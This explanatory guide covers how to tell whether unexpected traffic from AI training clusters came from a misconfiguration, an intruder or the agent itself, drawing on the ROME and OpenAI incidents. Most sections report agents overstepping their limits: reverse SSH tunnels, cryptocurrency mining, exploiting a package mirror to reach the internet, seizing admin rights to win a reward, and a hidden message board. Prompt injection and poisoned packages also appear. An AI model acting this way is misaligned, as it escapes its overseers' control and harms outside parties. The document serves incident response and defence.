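# Finding the cause of unexpected network activity on AI training infrastructure: configuration error, outside intrusion or the model's own actions

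## What can cause unexpected traffic from a training cluster?

A training cluster is a group of networked servers used to train an artificial intelligence model. Many of the models now in training are agents, meaning language models that run commands, edit files and install software to finish a task. An agent has to practise on a real computer, so a cluster for agents contains thousands of small, temporary ones. Some of these exchange data with the outside world, sending traffic out (egress) and receiving it (ingress). Most egress is routine, but occasionally a firewall (the device or service that permits or blocks connections according to a list of rules) logs something nobody on the team can explain, such as a sweep of connection attempts across internal machines or a long-running connection to an unknown address.

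Unexpected traffic from a training cluster has three possible causes: someone got a setting wrong, an outsider broke in, or the agent opened the connection on its own. Even experienced teams can overlook the agent, because it is a new kind of cause. *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper on Alibaba's ROME agent, reports that the developers first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside compromise, and only later traced their firewall's alerts to the agent's own commands. Investigators call this work attribution, which means establishing which actor caused an event, and on what evidence.

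### One episode, from task to reward

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a program grades the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. One attempt at one task is called an episode. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps of an episode at Amazon, where the tasks are bugs in real open-source programs.

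A worker program receives the task, consisting of a bug report, a copy of the code and a set of tests. It requests a sandbox, an isolated container or virtual machine in which the agent's commands will run. The cluster builds the sandbox from an image, a frozen copy of an operating system with the right software installed, downloading it from a registry if the machine has no copy. The worker then sends the task to the model server, a group of GPUs (the processors that run large models) holding recent weights. The model server returns text, some of which is a tool call, a structured request to run a command, execute code or use a service. The worker passes the command to a small program inside the sandbox, which runs it, and the worker returns the output to the model. This exchange repeats many times. In the runs that Yan and colleagues sampled, sandboxes spent 74 to 91 percent of their lifetime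 waiting for the model's next action.

When the agent stops, the training software extracts the agent's code changes, applies them in a separate sandbox and runs the tests there. The test results become the reward, a number sent to the trainer, which is the part of the cluster that updates the weights. *Orchard* (2026), an open-source framework, divides the work similarly, into a trainer, an inference service, a sandbox service and a driver for the loop between them.

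A language model only produces text. A worker turns the text into a command, and a process in the sandbox runs the command and opens the connection. "The agent contacted this address" is shorthand for this sequence, and an investigator who wants to prove it needs a record of every step. Some systems keep good records. *LEGO-RL* (2026), a system for training coding agents, sends every model call through a proxy, a relay program that also records what passes through it. The stored record of an episode, with its prompt, model output, tool calls and results, is called the transcript.

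Training clusters differ in where the agent's own software runs. Amazon's system runs it on workers outside the sandbox. In the system that trained ROME, requests to the model start inside the sandbox and a proxy forwards them. A connection from a sandbox towards the model server is therefore routine in the ROME system but a bad sign in Amazon's, and a responder who knows only one of the designs can misread it in the other.

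### Which parts normally send traffic out

The busiest legitimate source of outgoing traffic is usually the package mirror, an internal server that fetches software packages from public registries, keeps copies and serves them to the sandboxes. Agents install software often, and few developers want thousands of sandboxes contacting the registries directly. In its technical report on the July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI explains that it ran such mirrors to reduce direct outside access and make installation more reliable. Some of its workloads also had a web cache, a controlled relay for tasks that required browsing. A mirror or cache contacts the internet on behalf of the sandboxes, so the outgoing traffic carries its address instead of theirs.

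The traffic a sandbox is allowed to send depends on the task. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, describe a platform at the Chinese developer DeepSeek that gives every sandbox its own network rules. Their sample request allows PyPI, the public registry for Python packages, and blocks NPM, the equivalent for JavaScript.

Grading can also produce traffic, even when no agent is involved. Yan and colleagues tested the known correct fixes for 500 bugs, and 11 of the fixes received a different verdict when the sandbox had no outbound access, so some ordinary test suites evidently depend on the network.

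The trainer and the model server have the least need to contact unfamiliar destinations. They may send saved weights to storage or measurements to a monitoring service, but those destinations are few and rarely change. Huang and colleagues separate the trusted GPU servers from the sandboxes, except for a single permitted route, because the sandboxes run untrusted code and may reach outside networks. A connection to an unfamiliar destination is more alarming when it comes from a GPU server than when it comes from a sandbox.

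Before reaching the internet, traffic passes through a network gateway and a firewall. The gateway often replaces many internal addresses with one or a few public ones. An alert may therefore show the address of one sandbox, a mirror or the entire cluster, depending on which side of the gateway the firewall is on. The cloud provider's flow log adds the ports, data volumes and times of connections, but not their content.

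### Path, actor and reason

A configuration error is a setting that permits or produces traffic the operators did not intend. Yan and colleagues found one in their own system, where six containers were labeled as barred from the internet but all six reached it. Only a modified version of the software installed the rule that enforces the label. The current version accepts the label only if it also installs the rule.

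An external intrusion is unauthorized access by an outside party, including through stolen credentials or poisoned software. Emergent agent behaviour is any action the model takes that nobody asked for and the task did not require.

Evidence of a configuration error doesn't rule out an intrusion or action by the model. A configuration error explains how the traffic could get out, while intrusion and agent behaviour explain who or what sent it. A missing firewall rule, for example, could let out traffic from a test suite, an intruder or an agent, so finding one doesn't identify the sender. A partial exception is a setting that produces traffic directly, such as a wrong destination in a monitoring program's configuration file, but even then the traffic has a sender, which is the harmless monitoring program.

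Unexpected traffic can leave over a path that was already open or one that the actor forced open. AI agents have used both. The models in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reached the internet over a path that a misconfiguration had left open, while OpenAI's agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the package mirror.

Several things can lead an agent to generate unexpected traffic, including the task it is given. In a training run in May 2026, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet exercise, which referred to Google Drive files that the sandbox could not reach. The agent tried to make the package mirror fetch outside material for it, but failed.

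Unexpected activity can also result from the rewards a model receives in training. OpenAI's report describes another agent in training whose task was to give a social media post a particular timestamp, through an interface with no function for doing so. The agent discovered that its browser had full administrative rights, used them to take control of the machine, changed the time, and received a positive reward. Rewarding this approach makes the model more likely to use it in later episodes, and OpenAI's retrospective review found that such probing did increase over one training run. In a single episode, the effects of the task and the reward are hard to distinguish, because the reward is for finishing the task. Over many episodes, the history of rewards helps explain why a model keeps using forbidden means, while the task explains what it was trying to achieve each time. OpenAI's figures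 from a later evaluation suggest that both matter. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 (22 percent) that no model had ever solved. Unsolved tasks made up 93 percent of those that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised.

An agent may also act because of prompt injection, which is text in a web page, file or tool result that the agent treats as an instruction. These incidents are hard to assign to a single cause, because the agent takes the action but an outsider supplies the reason for it. Joint guidance on agentic AI from the Australian Signals Directorate and its American, Canadian, New Zealand and British counterparts gives configuration its own category of risk but puts prompt injection under "behaviour risks", with loophole-seeking and emergent capabilities. That grouping is reasonable for planning defences but too coarse for an investigation, because a model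 that follows a planted instruction needs a different repair from one that invents the same action.

Unexpected traffic can come from human intruders with familiar motives. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) examines attacks on exposed AI systems in which the intruders collected credentials, secured lasting access and mined cryptocurrency.

The table sets out five combinations. All the examples are invented.

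| Path | Actor | Reason | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Harmless software | Normal function of the program | A test suite downloads a sample data file, because an engineer forgot to apply the outbound rule to grading sandboxes. |
| Open | Agent | The task | An agent asked to repair a library notices that the internet is reachable and copies the finished repair from the project's public page. |
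| Closed, then forced | Agent | The task and past rewards | An agent that cannot download a file exploits a flaw in the package mirror to fetch it. |
| Closed, then forced | Attacker | Criminal aim | A thief uses an engineer's stolen key to add a firewall exception and starts a cryptocurrency miner. |
| Open | Agent, then an attacker's code | The task for the agent, criminal aim for the attacker | An agent installs a package with a name close to that of a popular one, and the package's install script sends the sandbox's credentials to a stranger. |

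The last row causes the most trouble in practice because labeling the cause "the agent" or "an intrusion" is only half right. The agent issued the install command as part of its job, but whoever wrote the script was responsible for the theft. Since the connection followed the command within seconds, comparing timestamps would suggest that the agent was to blame.

### Why training clusters are harder to diagnose than ordinary servers

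A sandbox runs unfamiliar code by design, so signs that would give away an intruder on a web server, where the operators know which programs should be running, are much weaker evidence there. At Amazon, code that no human has reviewed runs with full administrative rights inside containers that share an operating-system kernel with their neighbours, and Yan and colleagues say they do not claim protection against a malicious neighbour. Huang and colleagues report that agents scanned ports and services to find out which package mirrors they could reach, looking for existing solutions to copy. Hostile-looking activity can also be part of the assigned task. In one exercise on DeepSeek's platform, the agent was supposed to attack a separate target machine, but the attack commands ran inside its own container and crashed the kernel there.

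By the time somebody opens an alert, the sandbox that triggered it is usually gone, along with its running processes and any files that nobody copied out, and another sandbox may have its address. Huang and colleagues measured median lifetimes of 17.4 minutes for containers and 15.5 minutes for small virtual machines, though one in a hundred lasts over three hours. DeepSeek's platform can also change a sandbox's permissions as a task moves from one stage to the next, so whether a network path was open depends on when the traffic was sent.

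The large number of sandboxes makes it harder to trace an alert to its cause. One unit of DeepSeek's platform, about 160 machines, serves some 3 million sandboxes on a typical day, or about 35 a second. Roughly 2,000 sandboxes start each minute at that rate, so a clock that is off by one minute can point an investigator to the wrong ones. A single machine has held 3,200 containers at once. Amazon's system created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 training runs in two weeks.

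Shared credentials also make episodes harder to tell apart. Many of OpenAI's research workloads used one credential for the package mirror, so the credential alone could not distinguish one agent from another. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an intruder who steals an agent's keys acts under a trusted identity, so the audit logs (records of who requested or changed what) look legitimate. Developers can avoid much of this by isolating tasks. *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes a training system that runs each task in its own small virtual machine with fine-grained network policies and isolated credentials. Such isolation slows the system and uses more memory, which may be why it is not universal.

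Even when a connection is traced to the right sandbox, that sandbox's agent may not have made it. In an earlier version of Amazon's system, an unrelated container could run commands inside sandboxes whose outbound traffic was blocked, because the program that accepted commands did not check who was sending them. The system did not log requests to that program, so there are no logs to show whether this also happened outside testing. Amazon has since added a separate access token for each sandbox.

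Outsiders may also break into a cluster to use its GPUs. The Hacker News' *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (2026) reports that intruders installed cryptocurrency miners through an exposed component of Ray, a framework that spreads work over many machines. Amazon's system and *Orchard* both build on Ray. The intruders also altered the NVIDIA library that monitoring tools use to measure GPU activity, so a normal-looking dashboard is weak evidence that nobody is mining. Alibaba's researchers concluded that their own agent had mined cryptocurrency, among other things, so a responder who finds mining can no longer assume that an intruder is responsible and has to take both possibilities seriously.

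### What a wrong diagnosis costs

The remedies differ greatly in scale. A bad configuration rule takes minutes to correct. After an intrusion, the developer has to replace credentials and rebuild machines. If the agent is responsible, the developer may have to stop the run and set the model aside. OpenAI both started a full rebuild of the compromised cluster and, on July 25, stopped all training and use of the main model involved and of models derived from it.

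The most tempting mistake is probably to treat an agent's action as only a configuration error, because the error is often real and closing the path stops the alerts. But closing the path doesn't change the model's weights, and agents may find another way out, as they did at OpenAI. On June 27, responders there linked a port sweep to a cybersecurity evaluation, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop. After discovering a more serious compromise of the mirror on July 5, OpenAI revoked credentials and blocked the vulnerable routes, then restarted cybersecurity evaluations on July 7. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company believed it had fixed the problem. On July 8, agents reached the internet again and built a new message board by a different method. OpenAI notes that these agents had been in training while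 the earlier board and route were available. Closing a path also doesn't help outside organisations that an agent reached while it was open, and they may not know that anything happened.

If the traffic comes from a human intruder, only closing the port leaves the intruder's stolen keys and hidden programs in place. An intruder who has already set up another way in can still use it.

If a developer blames an intruder for something an agent did, the security team will replace keys and rebuild servers, and then the developer will load the same model onto the clean machines. The reverse error may become more common as stories of misbehaving agents spread. A developer who wrongly assumes that the model was mining cryptocurrency might discard months of sound training while the intruder's mining software keeps running. A developer can also identify the actor correctly but mistake the reason. If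 a planted instruction caused the behaviour, retraining the model leaves the poisoned page or file in place, where it can affect the next one.

On a training cluster, unlike on ordinary servers, cutting off all egress in response to harmless traffic can spoil the training itself. The 11 fixes whose verdicts changed without network access illustrate the problem, since a correct answer that fails its tests for lack of a connection earns the wrong reward. Blocking resources can also make tasks impossible, and OpenAI found that its models probed their surroundings most when expected tools or internet access were missing or faulty. A blanket block imposed on a false alarm could therefore encourage the behaviour it was meant to prevent. *LEGO-RL* avoids some of these problems by packing the files that tests depend on into the sandbox image, so that grading doesn't need the outside network.

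## How did Alibaba's researchers conclude that their agent was responsible?

A team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba built ROME, a language model with 30 billion parameters, for coding and other multi-step computer tasks. The team described it in *Let It Flow*, which appeared on December 31, 2025, and revised the paper in January 2026. Most of the paper concerns training software and test scores, and the incident takes up two paragraphs under a heading about safety data. According to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026), the incident gained wide attention only in March 2026, after Alexander Long, the founder of the AI research firm Pluralis, posted the passage on X.

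### From the firewall alerts to the model logs

Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security-policy violations from the team's training servers, and the team held an urgent meeting. Some alerts were for attempts to probe or reach resources on the internal network. Others were for traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital money by performing huge numbers of calculations.

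The researchers first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside compromise, which was sensible. *SecRespond* (2026), a benchmark that tests how well AI agents investigate hacked machines, includes an exercise in which a human intruder causes similar symptoms. The intruder gets in through a misconfigured database server, opens a reverse shell (a command session that the victim's machine initiates with the intruder's) and launches a miner disguised as a routine database process. The only two alerts in the exercise concern the reverse shell and its outbound connection.

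At Alibaba, the violations recurred intermittently over several training runs, with no clear pattern in time. A configuration error that produces traffic by itself tends to do so steadily or on a schedule, so the irregular timing was some evidence against that explanation. It was weaker evidence against an intruder, who may come and go.

The researchers then compared the firewall's timestamps with measurements from their servers and with their reinforcement learning records. The unexplained traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. This match is only modest evidence by itself, because agents call tools in almost every episode and ROCK, the team's sandbox manager, can run tens of thousands of sandboxes at once. The evidence would be stronger if the team had matched individual machines as well as times, but they do not say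 whether they did.

A firewall can record that a connection left a server, but the model logs are stronger evidence because they contain the text that the model produced beforehand. According to *Let It Flow*, the logs for these episodes showed that the agent had "proactively" made the tool calls and run the code that caused the traffic.

The researchers single out two actions. The first was opening a reverse SSH tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. SSH is the standard program for encrypted remote login. In a reverse tunnel, a machine behind a firewall uses SSH to connect to an outside machine, which can then use that link to send back connections the firewall would otherwise block. The second was using GPU capacity without authorization to mine cryptocurrency, which took computing power away from training.

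### What they observed and what they inferred

The researchers observed the alerts, their recurrence, the match in time and the tool calls. They could also observe, by reading the task prompts, that none requested tunnelling or mining. Their statement that the tasks did not require these actions is a judgement, though probably an easy one if the tasks were ordinary programming exercises.

The researchers' explanation for the agent's behaviour is an inference. They conclude that an agent can "spontaneously" produce hazardous behaviour during reinforcement learning, and they call the tunnelling and mining "instrumental side effects of autonomous tool use under RL optimization", which is ambiguous. In AI safety research, an instrumental goal is one that a system pursues because it helps with another goal, and theorists have long predicted that capable systems would seek money and computing power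 for this reason. But a side effect is normally unintended, so the phrase could also mean that the mining resulted incidentally from how the agent used its tools. The researchers report neither the model's written reasoning before the tool calls nor the rewards for those episodes, which might have shown which reading is right.

The researchers also offer little evidence that reinforcement learning caused the behaviour. To judge that, a reader would want to know whether it became more frequent during training, or whether the same model did it before training began. The team collected logs from the entire dataset and analysed them statistically, but published the resulting categories of problem (safety and security, controllability, and trustworthiness) without counts.

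The exact wording of the incident passage may not deserve close reading. In *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue for instrumental reasons*, a discussion on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, a commenter noted that someone at Pangram Labs had run the paper through the company's detector for AI-written text. The detector classified most of the paper as human-written but the incident passage as AI-written. Other commenters argued about how reliable such detectors are. If a language model did draft the passage, words like "proactively" and "instrumental" may not reflect a careful choice by the researchers, though the event itself could still be real.

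### What the researchers did not publish

The missing details are mostly ones that the team must have had, or could have looked up, at the time.

| Unpublished detail | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|
| Number of alerts and of episodes involved | How common the behaviour was, and how much the match in time proves |
| Commands in the tool calls | Whether the model wrote the tunnelling and mining commands or started a program that contained them |
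| Address at the far end of the tunnel | Who controlled the outside machine |
| Wallet that the miner paid into | Who stood to receive the money |
| Transcripts | What the task was, what the model had read and what reason it gave |
| How the team excluded an intrusion | Whether anyone looked for stolen credentials, altered images or malicious packages |

The address the tunnel connected to and the wallet set to receive the mined currency would be especially useful evidence. Some public services accept reverse tunnels from anyone, and programmers use them to show colleagues a website running on their own computer. If the ROME tunnel led to one of these services, the agent may have been copying a common programming technique. A private server with a criminal history would point to an outsider. A wallet already known from other malware would also suggest a thief, while a model could create a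 new wallet or copy an example from a mining program's documentation.

The researchers also do not explain how the traffic got out. Elsewhere in the paper they describe a component that enforces rules on each sandbox's outbound access, but they do not say whether those rules allowed this traffic, failed to stop it or had a gap that the agent found. A configuration error may therefore have let the traffic through even if the agent initiated it. Nor do they explain how a process in a sandbox gained use of GPUs meant for training.

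### Could a malicious package have done it?

A commenter on LessWrong asked why the researchers blamed the agent's own intentions, when the agent might have installed a malicious Python package. The commenter reasoned that an agent already running commands inside Alibaba Cloud gains almost nothing from a tunnel that lets an outsider in, while an outside attacker could use it to explore the system at leisure and look for GPUs to mine with. In this explanation, the agent issued an ordinary install command, the package opened the tunnel, and the package or its author started the miner.

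Similar attacks do happen. SC Media's *Malicious PyPI packages exploit ML models to deploy infostealer* describes three packages that posed as software for using Alibaba's AI services. Users downloaded them almost 1,600 times before PyPI removed them. GCVE's *Malicious code in aliyun-ai-labs-snippets-sdk (PyPI)* (2025) dates one of the three to May 2025, seven months before the ROME paper. These packages stole information, and nothing connects them with ROME. Corgea's *Malicious code in mypypipkg (PyPI)* describes a package whose mechanism is a closer match. It opens a remote-access tunnel through a popular code editor and sends the attacker a link to it. That package belongs to a campaign from April 2026, too late to explain Alibaba's alerts, but it shows that an agent could let an attacker in simply by using a malicious package.

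A poisoned package could also explain the pattern of the alerts. Alibaba's team drew its programming tasks from more than 20,000 code repositories and gave each task its own fixed software environment. If one environment contained a poisoned package, the suspicious traffic could return whenever that task came up. It would coincide with specific episodes in which the agent was running code and would look intermittent across several runs.

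The model logs are the researchers' best evidence that the agent was responsible. If the model wrote an SSH command with the reverse-tunnel option in a tool call, then a package did not open that tunnel. The researchers say that the agent "established and used" the tunnel, which suggests that they saw something like this. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, one participant found it hard to believe that competent researchers could read the logs and miss a planted instruction or an employee's mining code. Another replied that they could absolutely imagine it. The first participant also argued that researchers who had invented the story would have made more of it, which is a fair point against fabrication but doesn't rule out an honest mistake.

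The published description of the logs would also fit a malicious package. An agent that runs an install command starts the code execution that leads to network activity, even if it knows nothing about the package's contents. A planted instruction could even lead the model to write the tunnelling command itself. The researchers knew about these dangers, since the safety data they built afterwards included malicious files, vulnerable dependencies and tools with harmful side effects. They do not say whether they searched the original episodes for them.

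The argument from benefit has its own weakness because it assumes that the agent behaves sensibly. Models in training often try things that don't help them, so the fact that a tunnel is useless is weaker evidence about a model than it would be about a person. On the published evidence, the agent's commands probably caused the traffic, but it is much less certain that the model chose to open a tunnel or mine cryptocurrency.

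### Which model was it, and what was it doing?

It isn't certain that the agent was ROME. The two paragraphs about the incident don't use that name. They mention reinforcement learning, which suggests ROME in training, but they are in the part of the paper about preparing data and begin with the team generating recorded attempts at tasks. The team used several models for this. Elsewhere, the paper names Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and Anthropic's Claude as teachers, whose recorded attempts ROME later learned from. A participant in the LessWrong discussion noticed this and suggested that a teacher model may have been responsible. If so, ROME's reinforcement learning could not have caused the behaviour.

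The only apparent later statement from Alibaba is in the same discussion, where a participant quotes an early March 2026 post on X and labels it a follow-up from the company. According to the post, the team had asked a model to investigate abnormal CPU use on a server as a security audit, and the model "went off-script and decided to simulate a cryptocurrency miner" to create a suspicious process. The post is weak evidence because it came from an account called FutureLab2025, and only the participant's label connects it to Alibaba.

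If the post is genuine, the model would have started the miner itself, without a malicious package, because of its task. It was supposed to investigate a suspicious process and created one. It need not have been trying to gain money or computing power. Another participant thought that a teacher model might have been staging an attack for a student model to investigate. But the post does not fully match the paper. It describes a CPU problem and a simulated miner, while the paper describes GPUs diverted from training, and the quoted text does not mention the tunnel.

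Alibaba and the paper's lead author, Weixun Wang, did not immediately answer questions from The Block. Alibaba does not appear to have released the logs, and no independent group appears to have examined them.

### Where press accounts go beyond the paper

Many retellings give the agent a motive. The Block took "instrumental side effects" to mean that the agent had apparently decided computing power and money would help with its tasks. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* presented mining as a way to get a high score. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connected the case to the theory that AI systems will seek power whatever their main goal is. The opening post of the LessWrong discussion went furthest, stating that the model had "simply concluded" that money would be useful, and other participants objected. The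 researchers describe no such reasoning by the model and do not report that mining raised its reward.

Other additions affect the diagnosis more directly. heise online's *AI agent secretly mines cryptocurrency during training* reported that the researchers had ruled out prompt injection and any other manipulation, but they had ruled out only task prompts that asked for tunnelling or mining, so prompt injection remains possible. Live Science also wrote that the behaviour "wasn't seen in the training stage". The researchers wrote that their first warning did not come from the training curves, which are graphs of a model's progress, but the alerts came from training servers.

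The Block and The Cryptonomist (2026) treat the tunnel and the mining as separate incidents, but the researchers do not say whether both happened in the same episode. An investigator would want to know, because a tunnel followed by mining in a single sandbox would look more like an intruder's work.

News reports also overstate what is known about the response. Semafor wrote that alarms went off and ROME "was stopped", but the researchers do not mention stopping it. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* reported that the researchers had placed tighter restrictions on the model and improved its training. The paper's account of the incident supports the claim about training, since the team created examples of safe behaviour for later training, but it mentions no new network restrictions.

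The most elaborate version comes from grith, a company that sells a security product for coding agents. Its article, *Alibaba's AI Agent Hijacked GPUs and Dug Reverse SSH Tunnels*, adds that ROME entered cloud billing accounts and corporate digital wallets and authorized payments. None of this is in the researchers' account, and neither is a quotation about computing resources as a "universal sub-goal" that the article attributes to them.

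The OECD's *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026) probably adds no independent evidence for the story, even though it is an entry in an official database. Its summary is labeled as AI-generated, and its explanation for listing the case cites a wrongful-death lawsuit over a chatbot, which has nothing to do with ROME. The Axios article mentions a lawsuit of that kind in passing, so the entry probably draws on that article or a similar one.

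## What should responders do before they know the cause?

Responders have to act before they know whether a setting, an intruder or the agent caused an alert, because most sandboxes last only minutes and the trainer may already be updating the model on the affected episodes. Several early steps make sense in all three cases because they limit harm or preserve evidence. Many of these steps fit the voluntary guidance in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US government's standards institute (NIST), electronic intelligence agency (NSA) and civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA).

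### Cutting off the traffic

Responders should first restrict outbound traffic at a layer the workload cannot change. Code in a sandbox often runs with full administrative rights, so an agent or intruder there could remove a firewall rule that exists only inside the sandbox. Engineers should set the block in the cloud provider's network controls, at the gateway or on the host machine, using an account whose keys are not stored anywhere on the cluster. Depending on the cause, the block closes the gap left by a wrong setting, cuts an intruder's link to the machine, or protects outside organisations from an agent.

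Changing a firewall rule does not always end existing connections. On Amazon's cloud, the firewall attached to each virtual machine tracks connections it has already allowed, and these can continue after an engineer removes the rule that allowed them. A reverse tunnel could survive this way. A filter on the whole subnet (a section of the network) does not track connections, so it blocks existing traffic too. Responders should check the flow log afterwards to confirm that the traffic has ended.

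The block also has to cover any package mirror or web cache that the affected sandboxes can reach, since either could relay their traffic. Extending the block to every run could spoil sound training. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to limit agents to a strict list of approved destinations where possible, and to route any necessary traffic through a monitored gateway. On a cluster set up this way, responders can shorten the list for one run without changing the others.

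Next, engineers should pause the affected sandboxes rather than delete them. A paused sandbox stops acting but keeps its files, memory and process state. Before pausing anything, engineers need to switch off automatic clean-up, because a worker that gets no reply from a paused sandbox may record a failed tool call, end the episode and delete the sandbox. The cluster's management software may also replace a container that stops responding to health checks. Engineers should also stop the run from launching new episodes, or it will keep creating sandboxes with the same model and tasks.

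The agencies recommend single-use infrastructure, which makes it harder for an agent or intruder to leave something behind for later, but they also tell developers to collect and retain evidence. A developer can do both only if the system is built in advance to copy the evidence out of each sandbox before destroying it.

### Saving what will disappear

Investigators first copy the data that will vanish soonest, so they usually copy memory before disks. Memory can hold a program that has deleted its own file, the address at the far end of a tunnel, or a key that is encrypted on disk. The host can save a virtual machine's memory from outside the machine. Containers share the host's kernel, so engineers either save one container's processes with a special tool or copy the whole host's memory, including that of the other containers. Ordinary snapshots leave out the GPU's own memory. If the alert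 suggests cryptocurrency mining, responders should also list the processes using each GPU rather than rely on the monitoring dashboard alone.

Container logs are almost as short-lived. Kubernetes, the most widely used software for managing containers, normally removes a container's logs soon after the container itself, and by default it keeps records of events such as starts and failures for one hour. The gateway's record of which internal address used which public port can disappear even sooner. Responders should save that record and the list of which sandbox held which address, because a flow log alone may not identify the sandbox.

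The copies belong in separate storage where neither the cluster nor the agent can change them. Recording a cryptographic hash of each file (a short fingerprint that changes if the file does) lets investigators show later that nobody altered the file. Snapshots may contain working passwords and live malware, so few people should have access to them.

*Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners that CISA (2026) announced on May 1, raises the same concern about tampering. It recommends isolating agents where they cannot write to logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it. In an invented example, a malicious insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow both. An investigator who knew only that the logs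 were missing might suspect an intruder, or an agent concealing its own actions.

The team that owns the run has its own evidence to save. It should keep:

- the transcripts and rewards of the affected episodes, and of other attempts at the same tasks
- the exact checkpoint (saved copy of the weights) that produced them
- the random seeds, which fix the chance element in how the model picks its words
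- the task data, including the prompt, the files and the sandbox image
- the versions of the tools and packages that the sandbox used

The checkpoint is easy to lose, because many systems delete older copies to save space.

Even with all of this, a re-run may not reproduce the event. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that an agent can act differently on apparently identical prompts because of randomness in the model, differences in its context or changes in its surroundings. A re-run can show that a model tends to open tunnels in a given situation, but the transcript is better evidence of whether it opened the tunnel under investigation.

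### Credentials and training data

Blocking outbound traffic does not stop someone from using a stolen key elsewhere. The security team should revoke every credential the workload could reach, including keys in environment variables and mounted files, and temporary credentials that the cloud service issues to virtual machines. Disabling a key is better than deleting it, because investigators can still match it to entries in the audit log. Temporary tokens obtained with the key may keep working until they expire, so the team has to revoke them separately.

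If the cause turns out to be a harmless setting, replacing the keys will have meant a few hours of inconvenience. The disruption is greater when many runs share one key, because revoking it interrupts all of them. Issuing separate keys limits that disruption, but responders should still revoke a shared key that may have been stolen. Revoking keys may not stop an agent, because it may know a route that needs no key.

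Meanwhile, the run's owner should hold back the affected episodes from training. Training on them could reinforce any rule-breaking by the agent. If an intruder was in the sandbox, the files or test results may be false, and a configuration error can also make the grading wrong. Many training methods score each attempt by comparing it with other attempts at the same task, so one bad episode can distort how the model learns from the rest. The owner should therefore hold back all the attempts that are scored together with an affected one.

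The owner should set these episodes aside rather than delete them, because they are evidence and may turn out to be sound. If the trainer has already used some, the last checkpoint from before that point is especially valuable. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping a way to return a system to known-good behaviour, which in training means going back to such a checkpoint.

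### Watching longer or stopping now

Security teams sometimes let an intruder continue for a while so that they can find every machine and account the intruder controls. If they act on the first machine or account they find, the intruder may notice and switch to another. Watching an agent could likewise show what it was trying to do and whether other agents were involved.

The case for watching an agent is weaker. Good transcripts already record what it did, and the team can rerun the saved checkpoint in a sealed environment, with a fake server in place of the real destination. Waiting is also more dangerous, because agents work quickly and the next system they reach may belong to someone else. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) describes CISA guidance from early December for defenders facing more pervasive AI-driven attacks. That guidance concerns attacks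 from outside, but speed matters at least as much when the agent is the developer's own.

Stopping too much also does harm. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, points out that responders who cannot see why an AI system acted may misjudge how far an incident extends and suspend far more than they need to. The sensible default is to stop the affected run immediately and widen the stop if responders find signs of the same activity elsewhere. Letting the run continue while watching it is defensible only if all the traffic stays on systems the developer owns, the workload holds no useful credentials, and a person is ready to cut the connection at a time agreed beforehand.

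Developers can decide much of this before an incident. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a written policy of responses to defined scenarios, with tools to enforce it automatically. Automatic enforcement suits blocking and pausing, which engineers can reverse. It is poorly suited to deleting sandboxes, because a false alarm would destroy the evidence that it was false.

### Who needs to be on the call

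The call needs at least three groups of people, because each has information the others lack.

The security team can see firewall alerts, audit logs and records of known criminal addresses. It can tell whether somebody used a key from an unfamiliar place, but it may not know what the agent's task was.

Infrastructure engineers know which sandbox ran on which machine and what changed that morning. They might recognise the "unknown" address as a new storage service. They control the gateway and the hosts, so they carry out most of the first steps. But they usually have no reason to read transcripts and may not know how.

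The team that owns the run knows its tasks and rewards and can read the transcripts. It can explain that an agent might scan ports because the run is a cybersecurity exercise, but someone still has to check whether the exercise included the ports that were scanned. The team also has the most to lose from stopping the run, so someone from another team should have the authority to stop it.

Senior staff should also be involved in the decision to restart. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that the US guidance calls for company executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, after hearing the risks. A lawyer should join the response early, because some reporting deadlines are shorter than a typical investigation.

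The call should use a channel that the workload's credentials cannot open, since an intruder or agent that can read the company's chat could follow the response. Logs can be enormous, so investigators will probably want AI help reading them. They should not use the model under suspicion or a close relative of it, and any log may contain text written to mislead whatever reads it. Johnson reports that the agencies caution against relying solely on AI systems to monitor and restrain other models. Chris Painter, the president of the testing organisation METR, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on AI systems for this because there is so much data to review.

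### An order of investigation

Responders should pursue the three lines of inquiry in parallel. A team that takes them one at a time will be tempted to stop at the first fault it finds, and a large cluster nearly always has a configuration error. The times below are rough targets.

| When | What to do | Who leads |
|---|---|---|
| First 15 minutes | Restrict egress, switch off clean-up and pause the affected sandboxes | Infrastructure |
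| First 15 minutes | Stop new episodes, and stop the trainer from using the affected ones | Run owner |
| First hour | Copy memory, disks and short-lived logs | Infrastructure |
| First hour | Save transcripts, checkpoint, seeds and task data | Run owner |
| First hour | Revoke credentials and list every outside address contacted | Security |
| From the second hour: configuration | Compare the network rules in force at the time with the intended ones | Infrastructure |
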